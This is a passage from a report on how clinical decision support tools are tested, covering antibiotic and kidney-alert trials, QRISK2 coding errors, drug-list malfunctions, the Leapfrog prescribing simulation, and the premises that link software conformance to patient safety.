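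Two 2026 studies of antibiotic tools illustrate this variation. Both tools take a health worker through the patient's symptoms and a few measurements, which can include a rapid blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. The tools then apply rules to suggest a diagnosis and treatment.

Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 30 health centres in Cambodia to use a decision-support tool for patients with fever or to continue as usual. Health workers prescribed antibiotics to 56.1% of patients at centres with the tool and 60.5% at the other centres. After adjustment for age and sex, the confidence interval for the difference runs from a prescribing rate 24 percentage points lower with the tool to one 15 points higher.

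The interval is so wide because prescribing habits differed greatly between centres. When patients at the same centre tend to get the same treatment, each extra patient there adds little information. The researchers had planned for a correlation within centres of 0.025, but it was 0.43. By the standard formula, their 4,752 patients gave about as much information as 70 unrelated patients, whereas the plan implied about 960. The researchers concluded that the tool "did not reduce antibiotic prescription", but the trial was too imprecise to establish that.

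The health workers often disregarded the tool. When it advised against antibiotics, they prescribed them anyway for 45.6% of patients. They followed its advice to refer a patient to hospital in only 25 of 376 cases. Yet just 0.3% of the patients they did not refer at first later died or went into hospital, which suggests that many of the recommended referrals were unnecessary. (The researchers could not reach about one patient in seven after a week.)

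The effect was much larger in Rwanda. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ePOCT+, a tool for treating sick children, at 32 health centres. In consultations where nurses completed the tool's steps, they prescribed antibiotics to 24.5% of children, compared with 70.5% at centres without the tool. This reduction of 46 percentage points fell to 37 when the researchers also counted consultations in which nurses had not completed the steps. The share of children who failed to recover was about the same with and without the tool.

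However, the researchers chose which centres would start with the tool, and children at those centres were about twice as likely to go into hospital. The difference did not appear when the remaining centres adopted the tool later, so Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the first group of centres had sicker children to begin with. That is plausible, but random assignment would have made it easier to rule out harm from the tool. The centres with the tool also received mentoring and a dashboard that compared their prescribing with that of other centres, so the rules may not account for all of the drop in antibiotic prescribing.

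### Changes in patients' health

Effects on health are smaller and less certain than effects on care. Across 12 trials, Tsang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30) for avoiding adverse events such as unplanned hospital stays and drug reactions. If 10% of patients would otherwise have had an adverse event, that odds ratio would lower the share to about 8.7%. Eight of the 12 trials combined several interventions, and there were too few trials to estimate the effect of decision support by itself.

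Kwan and colleagues found 30 trials that reported results such as whether patients reached their target blood pressure. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of computerized decision support systems linked to electronic health records* (2014), covered only rule- or algorithm-based software. According to a summary by the physician Barry, its 16 trials with data on deaths included more than 37,000 patients, and about 6% died in each group. In June 2026, Aksu, Gashi and colleagues published the plan for a review of tools that apply clinical guidelines, *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. These tools are the kind closest to the examples in earlier sections, but the review itself has not yet been published.

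Studies that compare patients before and after a hospital installs a tool often give more impressive results, but those results are hard to trust. Hatton and colleagues report that the death rate among UK hospital patients with pneumonia caught outside hospital fell from 20.2% in 2009 to 10.4% in 2019. A hospital that installed a useless tool halfway through this period could easily have seen a large drop in deaths afterwards.

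Hatton and colleagues reviewed a study that reported 38% lower mortality after emergency departments introduced a pneumonia tool. Guideline-based prescribing had risen by only 6.7%, and patients received their first antibiotic 8.5 minutes sooner. They doubt that such small changes could have prevented so many deaths. The patients treated after the tool arrived were also younger and less ill, and the study's statistical adjustments may not have fully accounted for that difference.

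### An accurate alert that did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It affects about 15% of hospital patients but causes no symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. An alert could help staff notice it, and many hospitals have introduced one. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island that tested whether such an alert helps patients.

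Their alert applied widely accepted criteria from an international guideline group, Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes. The criteria use blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A patient meets them if creatinine rises by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the previous seven days.

The record system randomly assigned 6,030 patients who met the criteria to alerts or usual care. For the 3,059 patients in the alert group, a message appeared whenever a clinician authorized to order treatment opened the record. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the message did not reappear for 48 hours. It let the clinician add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of suitable tests, but it gave no advice specific to the patient. For the other 2,971 patients, the system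 recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it.

By the standard of its own criteria, the alert was almost perfectly accurate. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have kidney injury, because the laboratory later corrected their creatinine results. The alert also changed what clinicians did, but patients did no better overall:

| Result | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
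| Staff recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Death within 14 days, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death within 14 days, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

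The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death. The relative risk for patients with alerts was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction, and the interval makes even a 10% reduction unlikely.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group. The relative risk of death was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72), and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.003). The death rate in the usual-care group matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial, so it does not seem to have been unusually low.

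There are also reasons to doubt the finding. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Adjusting for differences between patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58. The researchers checked whether the extra fluids, the drugs patients received, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts explained the deaths, and none did. At the teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, so chance may explain why the two groups had opposite results.

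Wilson and colleagues say that the results at the non-teaching hospitals should be used only to generate hypotheses. Yet they write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to run the trial without patients' consent, "proved incorrect". The first, more cautious reading seems right. The deaths are a good reason to monitor similar alerts closely, but they do not establish that the alert caused any of them.

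The lack of benefit is easier to explain, because the criteria define who has kidney injury but not what to do about it, and no treatment has been proven to reverse it. A more specific alert might work better. Wilson later led a trial of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, published as *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023). Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reported that clinicians stopped more of these drugs when they saw the alerts, and that outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients.

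*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with a package of recommended care. Again, care changed but outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse.

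### Two blood glucose targets

Sometimes two sets of rules contradict each other and each has expert support. Blood glucose often rises in critically ill patients, and high glucose was associated with more deaths, but in the 2000s specialists disagreed about how far to lower it. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit, which found fewer deaths with a tight target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre. A second trial at the same centre, with 1,200 medical patients, found fewer complications but no reduction in deaths.

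Many professional organisations later recommended tight control. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, a US programme for improving surgical care made it a measure of quality, and two American medical associations recommended it in 2007 and 2008, citing the highest grade of evidence.

Suppose one tool aims for a glucose level of 81 to 108 and another accepts anything below 180. For a patient at 150, the first recommends more insulin and the second does not. Each can pass a conformance test against its own rules. Experts might disagree about which recommendation is right, because intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand had not adopted the tighter target despite recommendations to do so. A confirmed diagnosis would not settle the question, since the tools agree about the patient's condition and disagree only about the treatment. Measuring glucose after treatment would favour the tool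 with the tighter target, because it lowers glucose more.

The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, compared these two approaches. More patients died within 90 days under the tight target, and more had episodes of dangerously low blood glucose. *Strict glycemic control to prevent surgical site infections in gastroenterological surgery* describes the moderate target as below 180, while *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* gives it as 140 to 180. The second paper also reports that the American associations changed their recommended target in 2009 because of the trial.

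*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that usual care in those countries had been almost identical to the trial's moderate protocol. An audit against the American recommendations would have marked this care as wrong, even though fewer patients died under the moderate protocol.

### Rare rules and later versions

Even a large trial provides almost no evidence about a rule that seldom applies. Suppose a tool has a rule about a drug interaction that arises in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial of 6,000 patients, about the size of the kidney alert trial, would include an average of 0.6 such patients and would have a 55% chance of including none.

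If only half of the patients are in the group with the tool, that group would include an average of 0.3 patients whom the rule could affect, and there is a 74% chance that it would include none. The group would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single patient's recovery or death would still not show whether the rule was right. But a tool that advises on a million patients a year would apply the rule about 100 times a year.

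A tool may also have many rare rules. If it has 500, and each applies to a different 1 in 10,000 patients, together they affect 5% of patients, or about 300 in a trial of 6,000. The trial's average result includes those patients but could not reveal that one of the rules was dangerous. Evidence for a rare rule has to come from research on the drugs themselves. Testers can use an invented patient to check whether the tool applies the rule, which matters for any argument that the tool is safe.

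Trial results also apply to a particular version of a tool. Before releasing Exandra, its developers fixed the most important problems reviewers had found, so the released version differs from the one that scored 95.5%. It is probably better, but nobody has measured by how much. The guidelines it is based on also change every year.

Developers cannot run a new trial after each update, but they can compare the old and new versions' advice on the same patients. If the advice stays the same for every patient in an earlier trial, the trial's result probably still holds for similar patients in similar clinics. Developers need new evidence about whether the new advice is better if it differs for many of those patients.

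## Whether the installed system still follows the rules

A version number identifies a tool's software and rules, but the tool's output at a hospital also depends on things its developers do not control. The hospital's record system supplies the patient data, usually as codes. Local staff choose the settings, and other companies update the other software and the drug lists that the tool relies on.

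Suppose the invented antibiotic tool passes all 36 of its test cases at the developer's office, and a hospital then installs it. The hospital's records may use an allergy code the tool does not recognise, so the tool treats allergic patients as not allergic. A local committee may switch off rule 3 because the tool abstains too often. After an update, the laboratory's software may send the filtration rate in millilitres per second, which turns a healthy 90 into 1.5 and makes the tool abstain for everyone. Or new research may show that class A is safe down to a rate of 25, which would make the limit of 30 out of date.

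An installed tool malfunctions when it does not behave as its designers intended. The unrecognised code and the wrong units both cause malfunctions. The missing rule 3 is a malfunction if someone switched it off by accident, but if the committee decided to switch it off, the hospital has changed its own specification. The outdated limit is not a malfunction, because the tool still does what its designers intended.

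### Wrong codes in a heart-risk calculator

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It is a statistical formula derived from patient data rather than a set of rules, but British doctors apply written thresholds to the result. National guidance recommends statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. The threshold was 20% until 2014. A tester can check the software the same way they would check a set of rules, because the formula determines the correct score for any set of inputs.

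The software company TPP built the QRISK2 calculator into SystmOne, its record system for general practices, so that the calculator could take its inputs from the patient's record. QRISK2 used Read 2 clinical codes and SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so someone had to match each code with its counterpart. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that mistakes in matching the two sets of codes made the problem worse.

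David Geddes of NHS England explained in *In full*, a letter to the affected practices, that QRISK2 scores could be wrong when the calculator took its inputs from the patient's record or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. The errors did not affect the score if a doctor cleared the boxes and typed in the details. They also did not affect the online version or the calculators in other practice systems, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017).

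The errors could have affected scores from 2009 onwards, but TPP did not identify them until April 2016. It then disabled the calculator at the medicines regulator's direction, as reported in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, and restored it in June with new code mappings. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

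The regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to these patients to be low. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, but even a small error matters near a treatment threshold. A patient with a true risk of 10.5% and a score of 9.5% might have missed out on a statin, while the opposite error could have put someone on the drug for years without good reason. Grant Ingrams, a doctor on a national committee for general practice IT, told Pulse that a patient whose high risk had gone unnoticed might since have had a stroke or heart attack. The official accounts give no estimate of how many patients this happened to.

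Recalculating the scores could not fully establish who had received the wrong treatment. The new scores used each patient's current age and health, so part of any change was unrelated to the error. Patients who had started statins because of a wrong score were harder to assess, since the drug had lowered their cholesterol and nobody could tell what their score would have been without it. The letter suggested explaining this to them and letting them choose between continuing the drug and a trial without it. The patient review programme ran until October 2017, 18 months after TPP found the error. TPP funded a payment of £6.50 per affected patient to practices.

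### The test that would have caught the error

To find this error, a tester has to enter a coded diagnosis in an invented patient's record and let the calculator fill in its own boxes. Typing values into the calculator could not have revealed the error, however many cases the test included. The tester can get the expected score by typing the same facts into the online calculator.

For example, rheumatoid arthritis raises a patient's QRISK2 score. If the record contains a code for it that is missing from the mapping, SystmOne leaves the arthritis box empty and returns, say, 8%. The tester ticks the box in the online version and gets 11%. (The disease and the scores are invented for this example.)

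The tester needs a patient for every code that should count as a disease, because a record system may have several codes for the same disease and the mapping may be wrong for only one of them. The tester also needs some patients with similar codes that should not count, such as a family history of the disease. A script could create these patients. The list of codes should come from clinicians or the formula's developers, not from the mapping itself.

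Comparing the two calculators did not require access to TPP's software. In December 2015, four months before TPP identified the error, researchers in Leicester noted two differences between them in LCBRU's *QRisk recalculation discussion* (2015). SystmOne had one box for diabetes where the original calculator separated types 1 and 2, and it had an extra box for a personal history of cardiovascular disease. The researchers planned to ask on a user forum how these differences would affect the results. No evidence links the differences to the mapping errors, but entering the same patients in both calculators could have exposed those errors too.

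The way a practice enters data can cause the same kind of failure. INPS's *QRISK2 and Local Templates*, a note from another software supplier, describes a safety notice about a locally made data-entry form. The form saved codes that the QRISK2 calculation did not use, so testing with standard codes entered directly would have missed the problem. A practice that designs its own forms needs to enter some test patients through them.

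Removing the automatic link still leaves room for error. The supplier Ardens decided not to build an integrated calculator for QRISK3, the newer version of the formula, and directs doctors to the online one. It warns them about human error when they look up risk factors and enter each value themselves.

### When a drug list changes

Many alerts check whether a patient is taking any drug on a list. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose because the logic did not properly consider how patients take a drug, for example as a tablet or as eye drops.

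One healthcare organisation had an alert for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them stop. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, a tablet. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it automatically joined the list, because the organisation had built the list from ingredient names. Nobody had edited the alert, but it no longer appeared for smokers who used the spray for dry eyes and took nothing to help them quit. One of the researchers checked the list after happening to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

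This alert correctly checked for drugs on the list but no longer identified smokers without treatment, so whether it still followed its rules depends on which layer of the specification the tester uses. Rerunning the old test cases after the database update would not have revealed the problem, because they were written before the spray existed.

At several organisations, alerts that recommend beta-blockers for certain heart patients failed to fire for patients who used the beta-blocker timolol only as eye drops for glaucoma. A COVID vaccine scheduling tool that gave priority to people on long-term steroids, which weaken the immune system, wrongly counted steroid injections into a joint.

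An alert can also malfunction because it takes into account how a drug is given. One organisation's alert for duplicate drugs ignored pairs that patients take by different routes. This is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also stopped the alert from appearing when a patient on an oral anticoagulant, which prevents blood clots, received an injected one as well. Wright and colleagues conclude that whether the alert ignores such pairs should depend on the drug.

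Comments from annoyed users exposed three of the nine malfunctions, all of them alerts that fired when they should not have. One alert called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, and a user responded "cyclosporine is eye drops!" Clinicians are much less likely to report a missing alert, since they may not know that it should have appeared. Three of the nine malfunctions were alerts that failed to fire, and the paper explains the discovery of only one, the varenicline alert.

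Wright and colleagues recommend considering whether to restrict by route even drugs that currently have only one route, since a new form may appear later. They also suggest searching for lists that contain both a form that acts throughout the body and one that acts locally, because such lists are often wrong. Drug databases often change daily or weekly, so ideally the system would automatically notify staff of each new form of an existing drug. A tester could then write a test case for it.

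### Monitoring how often alerts fire

Hospitals can also look for malfunctions by reviewing records of past alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. In the first half of 2023, Mayo's record system logged about 51 million alert events in hospital care, from about 3,125 different alerts. About 1,500 of those alerts interrupt the user.

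The team counted how often users overrode each interruptive alert and looked for points where the trend at least doubled or halved. It excluded alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff then reviewed the most frequently overridden alerts in one session. If the panel could not explain an alert's behaviour, the team interviewed its builders and users.

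Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight had been stable and three had risen sharply, including one that warns that a patient's isolation precautions do not match their infection. That alert spiked in April 2023, mostly at one site, but the technical staff found no logic errors or software changes. Around that time, Mayo had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID. Many nurses at the site were also new, and they saw monitoring isolation as the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them.

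This alert would probably have passed the same conformance test before and after the spike. Al Wahsh and colleagues call it a malfunction because they use the word for any undesired output in a clinical workflow, even from an alert that works as designed. Their broader definition is useful for deciding which alerts to improve, but a hospital that counts its malfunctions should state which definition it uses.

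The method is better at finding alerts that fire too often than alerts that fail to fire. The team ranked alerts by frequency, so an alert that had rarely fired would be unlikely to reach the panel if it stopped. A partial failure is even harder to detect. For example, the smoking alert might fire 1,000 times a month but wrongly fail to fire for five patients who use the nasal spray. Random variation would hide that loss, because it would typically move the monthly count up or down by about 30.

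Counts are more useful when an alert stops completely. If an alert normally fires twice a month, at random, it has about a 14% chance of not firing in a given month but only a 0.25% chance of not firing for three months. Three months without the alert would therefore be a good reason to run a test case.

A change in how often an alert fires does not by itself show whether anything is wrong. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports that one alert went from 12,872 firings a week to 42,527 after a redesign, even though it fired for fewer patients. Users clicked the link in the alert 0.67 times per patient before and after the redesign. Someone still had to decide whether the extra firings were acceptable when use had not increased.

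### Testing in the live system

A team can test an alert on real data before clinicians see it by running it silently. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes three alerts about palliative care for emergency patients. They ran hidden for four weeks and fired 844 times in about 9,000 visits, so the team knew how many interruptions to expect. To find out whether the alerts fired for the right patients and whether they missed anyone, a team also has to review patients' records. The Dallas team, for example, found through its silent run that its stroke alert did not fire for drugs ordered "as needed".

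*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Chinese laboratory company uses real reports to test each new rule for deciding which test results can go out without a human check. Each new rule starts with the label "pending verification". When the rule is applied to a patient's report, a technician sees its result and records whether it is correct. If the result is wrong, the technician has to delete the rule and write a new one, because the system does not allow edits to existing rules.

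Of 833 rules, 782 passed this check and 51 (6%) failed. Human error caused almost two-thirds of the failures. For example, one rule had a letter in the wrong case, so its warning never appeared.

The company then checks whether the rules cover everything a technician would look for. The software releases a type of report automatically only after technicians have issued a set number of that type, such as 3,000, without correcting a result the rules had approved. If a technician makes such a correction because a rule is missing or unsuitable, the count returns to zero. Technicians gave reasons for 47 changes at this stage. None involved a rule that ran incorrectly, but 18 required a new rule and 15 required a different limit, so many of the remaining problems were in the content of the rules.

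The technicians' confirmations are weaker evidence than they may appear, because a technician who sees the tool's answer first may be inclined to agree with it. The company also averaged fewer than five checks per rule, so invented boundary cases are still necessary.

### Retesting after each change

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, advise hospitals to test their prescribing systems at least once a year or after upgrades. If a hospital can run its test cases automatically, it makes sense to do so after every change to the software, the settings, the code mappings or the drug database. But the old cases cannot detect every problem:

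| What changes | Do the old cases reveal the problem? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone introduces an error in the code mapping | Yes, if a case uses the affected code | A case for every code that should count |
| Someone switches off a rule | Yes, if a case depends on that rule | Asking whether the change was deliberate |
| A new form of a drug enters the database | No | Automatic notice of new forms, and new cases |
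| Research makes a rule out of date | No | A date by which clinicians must review each rule |
| Clinicians start working differently | No | Monitoring of firings and users' comments |

The test patients also have to pass through the hospital's real record system. Rerunning the invented antibiotic tool's 36 cases in the developer's office would not reveal a change in the units the laboratory uses to send filtration rates.

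### How the Leapfrog simulation works

Many US hospitals test their installed prescribing alerts with a simulation from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals. Almost 3,000 hospitals used it in 2024, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Under Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2024), prescribers at adult and general hospitals must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders in a computer system that checks for errors, and the system must alert them to at least 60% of the common, serious errors in the simulation.

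A hospital receives 10 to 14 invented patients, each with details such as age, weight, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its live record system as if they were real. A clinician then enters a set of drug orders for them and records how the system responds. An order counts as a success if the system gives the right warning or blocks the order. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of test orders that the hospital's system allows the clinician to enter. Orders for drugs that the hospital does not stock are not counted, but an order still counts as a failure if the system lacks the required kind of alert.

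Experts based almost all of the orders on real drug errors that injured or killed a patient. Some orders, for example, contain an excessive dose. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* reports an error of this kind in England. A four-year-old needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day, but someone using an electronic prescribing system entered 15,000.

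Hospitals run the simulation and record the results themselves, so Leapfrog takes some precautions against cheating. Each hospital gets a slightly different version and has six hours to finish it. Some of the orders are harmless and should not trigger an alert, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them. It disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals each year for this or for taking too long.

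Classen and colleagues found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. In 2018, hospitals averaged 85.6% on basic checks, such as those for allergies, but only 46.1% on checks that need more information about the patient, such as a diagnosis or kidney function. The number of participating hospitals grew from 157 to 1,812 over the same period, so the rise partly reflects a change in which hospitals took part.

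The expected answers come from Leapfrog's experts rather than each hospital's own specification. Suppose a hospital's system gives the right alert for 26 of 40 dangerous orders, a score of 65%. The hospital's drug safety committee had deliberately switched off 10 of the 14 missing alerts, and the other four failed to fire. The system therefore followed the hospital's own rules in 36 of the 40 cases (90%). Only the four failures are malfunctions, but all 14 missing alerts lower the Leapfrog score equally.

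The committee may have had good reasons, since clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, but it may also have been wrong. Classen and colleagues suggest that some hospitals rely on pharmacists to notice duplicate drugs, but they point out that the simulation is based on cases in which patients were harmed despite a pharmacist's review. A hospital therefore needs both results. Checking the system against the hospital's own specification shows which four alerts to repair, and comparing it with Leapfrog's answers shows 10 decisions to reconsider.

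### The same drug knowledge base in 358 hospitals

Co and colleagues used the simulation to compare how Medi-Span, a commercial knowledge base that supplies the rules for drug alerts, performed in the laboratory and in hospitals. In the laboratory, they tested it with every alert switched on and without a hospital record system, using a version of the simulation that one hospital had taken in 2018. They then examined the scores of 358 hospitals that used Medi-Span between 2017 and 2019. They excluded checks concerning laboratory results and drug levels because they could not test these in the product alone.

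Medi-Span scored 94%. The hospitals averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. The gap was much larger for some kinds of check than for others:

| Type of check | Medi-Span with all alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Interaction between drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
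| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Local settings probably explain much of the difference. Hospitals can choose how severe an interaction must be before an alert appears, how far a dose must exceed the recommended one, and which classes of drug trigger a warning about duplicates. Missing data can also stop an alert from appearing. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals find it hard to keep pregnancy status accurate in the part of the record that alerts use, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus may not appear.

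Hospitals did better than the product on wrong routes, partly because they can prevent these errors without an alert. For example, some hospitals let prescribers order the cancer drug vincristine only for intravenous use, so nobody can order it for injection into the spinal fluid.

The choice of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores after adjustment for hospital type. In preliminary results from 2024, all 17 hospitals in one group had the same record system and knowledge base, yet their scores ranged from 69% to 93%. In another group of 16, scores ranged from 26% to 89%. A laboratory test of the product could not have predicted which of these hospitals had a problem.

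The 94% comes from a single version of the simulation, and no clinician had to work with all those alerts switched on, so it should not be read as a target. The study also lacked information on what each hospital had intended, so it cannot separate deliberate choices from malfunctions. Some of its authors work for Medi-Span's maker, which has an interest in attributing low scores to hospitals' settings. However, scores varied widely among hospitals that use the same products, which supports that explanation.

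### Whether higher scores mean fewer injuries

The main evidence that Leapfrog scores matter for patients is a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues. They examined 1,000 adult admissions at five community hospitals between October 2008 and September 2010, and compared the rate of preventable drug injuries with the hospitals' Leapfrog scores. A score 5 percentage points higher was associated with about four fewer preventable injuries per 100 admissions (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 7.4), a relative reduction of 43% (12% to 63%).

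The study covered 1,000 admissions but compared only five hospitals. A hospital with better alerts may also have more pharmacists, better-trained staff or healthier patients, and five hospitals are too few to separate these explanations. The study was also cross-sectional, so it compared hospitals over the same period and did not track whether injuries fell at a hospital when its score rose.

The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Leapfrog Group (2010) describes a version of the simulation from those years with 50 orders for adult hospitals, so a gain of 5 percentage points means a correct alert on only two or three more orders. Such a small improvement in the alerts seems unlikely to prevent 43% of injuries by itself.

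The estimate becomes even less plausible when extended to larger differences. In another paper, Leung, Keohane, Amato and other colleagues studied the introduction of computerised ordering at five Massachusetts community hospitals, probably the same ones, and found 7.0 preventable injuries per 100 admissions afterwards. If each 5 points prevented 4.2 injuries per 100 admissions, a hospital that started at that rate and raised its score by 10 points would end up with fewer than zero. The relative estimate avoids this problem, but it implies that the national rise of 11.7 points between 2009 and 2018 should have reduced preventable injuries by about 73%. Classen and colleagues, however, cite reports that medication safety was still unacceptably poor. If better alerts do reduce injuries, the true effect is probably much smaller than the 2013 estimate.

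The 2013 study also looked at a broader outcome that combined preventable injuries with potential ones, meaning errors that could have harmed a patient but did not. It found no statistically significant link between this outcome and the scores. This makes it harder to argue that alerts explain the lower injury rate, since alerts are supposed to work by stopping dangerous errors.

It does not rule out the claim, because preventable and potential injuries can move in opposite directions. After the Massachusetts hospitals introduced computerised ordering, preventable injuries fell by 34%, while potential injuries rose from 44.4 to 57.5 per 100 admissions. Potential injuries make up most of the broader outcome, and many may be errors that the simulation does not test.

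*Relationship between medication event rates and the Leapfrog computerized physician order entry* (AHRQ PSNet, 2014), a US government agency's summary of the 2013 study, concludes that systems that pass the simulation are likely to prevent medication errors. The study covered five hospitals at one point in time, which is not enough to support such a general conclusion.

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with actual injuries. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (2023) relates the scores to clinicians' experience of their record systems, and *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (2021) relates them to public reporting of hospital quality. Neither uses data on real patients. Co and colleagues did not measure injuries either, and in 2026 they still cited the 2013 study for the link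 between scores and injuries. A convincing replication would follow many hospitals over several years and check whether injuries fall where scores rise. Thousands of hospitals already have scores, so most of the work would be reviewing patients' records to count injuries.

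## What each kind of test can show about safety

To get from a passed conformance test to the conclusion that a tool is safe for patients, one has to accept four premises:

1. The installed tool does what its specification says.
2. The specification asks for the right action.
3. The data describe the patient truly.
4. People act on the output as the designers assumed.

A conformance test supports only premise 1. Each premise can fail in the invented antibiotic example. Premise 1 fails when the software treats a blank pregnancy field as "not pregnant". Premise 2 fails for a patient who is allergic to both classes, because the rules require class B. Premise 3 fails for the woman whose record wrongly lists an allergy to class A. Premise 4 fails if a doctor who has grown used to abstentions dismisses one unread and prescribes class A to a pregnant patient.

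| Premise | Evidence that supports it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool follows its specification | Conformance tests in the live system, proofs about the rules, monitoring of alerts | Untested inputs, and later changes to software, codes or settings |
| 2. The specification is right | Trials of the recommended treatments, review by independent clinicians, outcome studies of the tool | Rare rules, patients unlike those in the trials, newer research |
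| 3. The data are true | Comparing records with the patients themselves, for example by formally assessing recorded allergies | Records at other hospitals, and facts for which the tool has no field |
| 4. People act as assumed | Watching users at work, records of overridden alerts, trials that measure prescribing | Whether an override was right, and how people behave in other clinics |

Testers can check premise 1 more directly than the others, but it often fails somewhere. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022), an article on Australian law, cites a survey in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction in their decision-support tools. The figure doesn't measure how often the tools gave wrong outputs, because a single faulty alert was enough for an officer to report a malfunction.

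Tests on invented patients cannot support premise 3, because those patients' data are true by definition. The boundary between premises 1 and 3 depends on where the test starts. In the QRISK2 case, tests that started from the patient's record could have found the error. But no test of the software will find a diagnosis that a clerk entered in the wrong patient's record.

Premise 4 can fail in two ways. Prictor cites figures showing that clinicians disable or ignore alerts in 49% to 96% of cases. Other clinicians trust a tool too much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) calls this automation bias in its guidance on decision support. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. A designer who assumes that doctors will catch the tool's mistakes therefore needs evidence for that assumption.

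A made-up example shows how much conformance can contribute. Suppose premise 1 fails for 1% of patients, premise 2 for 3%, premise 3 for 6% and premise 4 for 20%. At least one premise then fails for between 20% and 30% of patients, depending on how much the failures overlap. Perfecting the software's conformance would lower that share by at most one percentage point. Not every failure harms someone, since a doctor may be right to ignore the advice. But a team that works only on premise 1 may be working on the smallest problem.

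### A pain alert that a drug maker paid for

Premise 2 can fail because of an honest mistake or outdated research. It can also fail because someone wrote the rules for a purpose other than good care. This happened at Practice Fusion, a company that gave doctors free health record software and got part of its income from drug companies that paid it to create alerts.

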